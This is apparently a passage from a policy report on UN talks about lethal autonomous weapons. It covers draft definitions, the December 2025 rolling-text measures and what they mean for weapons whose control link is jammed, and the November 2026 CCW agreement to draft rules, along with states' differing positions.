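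The group's working definition covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by its operator. In a session transcribed by the United Nations, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of the purpose it was designed for. A drone that searches for targets only when jammed would therefore fall under the definition even if an operator approved every strike while the link worked. The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, depends on what people intend the weapon to do.

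The chair also recorded that a "specific group of targets" means one that the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. A weapon that selects targets from a general class counts as autonomous. A weapon that only keeps tracking a locked target or flies to a listed depot would normally fall outside the definition, so rules based on that definition would not cover most of the fallbacks that complete an attack.

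Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), warns that the phrase "operating together" leaves the boundaries of a system unclear. Different sensors and computers in a network may contribute to each attack, so it isn't always possible to know the combination in advance. Jamming makes this harder because it can cut off the operator's station or a reconnaissance drone mid-flight. Lundgren and Wood think the wording about loss of life is also too broad, since a weapon that attacks only equipment can kill people with falling debris.

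The most detailed measures, several of which would affect a jammed weapon, appear in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December. Delegates had provisionally agreed to them, on the understanding that none would be final until everything was agreed.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What it would mean after jamming cuts the link |
|---|---|
| Limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | The limits still apply if the weapon's software enforces them |
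| Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission without human intervention | It could not widen its search, since nobody could approve the change |
| Make timely deactivation possible "and/or" build in self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | A deactivation command would not arrive, but an automatic mechanism could still work |
| Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and restrict it to military objects | Spoofing could still move the perimeter |

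Because of the "and/or", a state could meet that measure with a deactivation command alone, which jamming blocks. If the draft said "and" instead, every autonomous weapon would also need a mechanism that works without a link. The draft is much less exact than Amended Protocol II, because it gives no figure for how long a weapon may operate, how large an area it may search or how often self-destruction may fail. It also introduces these measures with "should", but its language is firmer where it forbids using an autonomous weapon if the attackers cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. That would rule out a long search by a poorly tested weapon.

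Delegates kept changing the text until the last night, so the adopted wording may differ from the draft. In den Bosch removed one paragraph during the final week, as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records. Austria said it had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the final report as "significantly watered down".

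The rule against changing the mission evidently survived in some form, because Turkey interpreted it on the evening the text was adopted. Its delegate understood the rule to permit autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised beforehand, and said the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a jammed weapon could begin searching for targets if someone had approved that fallback before launch.

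### The agreement of 21 November 2026

In November the CCW's member states met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report. On the 21st they agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and states left open whether it will be legally binding.

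News outlets described this outcome differently. The Science Diplomat presented it as progress after 13 years of discussion. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, treated it as a delay until 2028 and reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the lack of a treaty mandate to both Russia and the United States. These accounts are compatible, because a group can draft rules without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. But the result falls well short of the binding instrument that the ICRC wanted states to negotiate in 2027. Three days before the agreement, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) had urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

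The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records the position Russia had set out at a preparatory meeting in September. Russia considers existing law sufficient and sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. The state that launches a weapon would then decide what the weapon does when its link is jammed. At the same meeting, Austria argued that another mandate only to discuss the issue would resolve nothing.

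The Science Diplomat reports that the United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States had argued in 2025 that human control was a new term and not a requirement of the law of armed conflict. It wanted the experts to spell out existing duties, along with measures for carrying them out.

That approach could help with lost links, because a precise account of the duty to cancel, even a non-binding one, could specify when a weapon has to break off after losing contact. A treaty that only required "human control" would leave states arguing over whether a command sent before launch was enough. But a state can ignore non-binding guidance when it becomes inconvenient, and this guidance would be most inconvenient under heavy jamming, when an army would have to abandon the most attacks. The CCW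 works by consensus, so either Russia or the United States could block a stricter text in 2028, and a new protocol would bind only the states that joined it.
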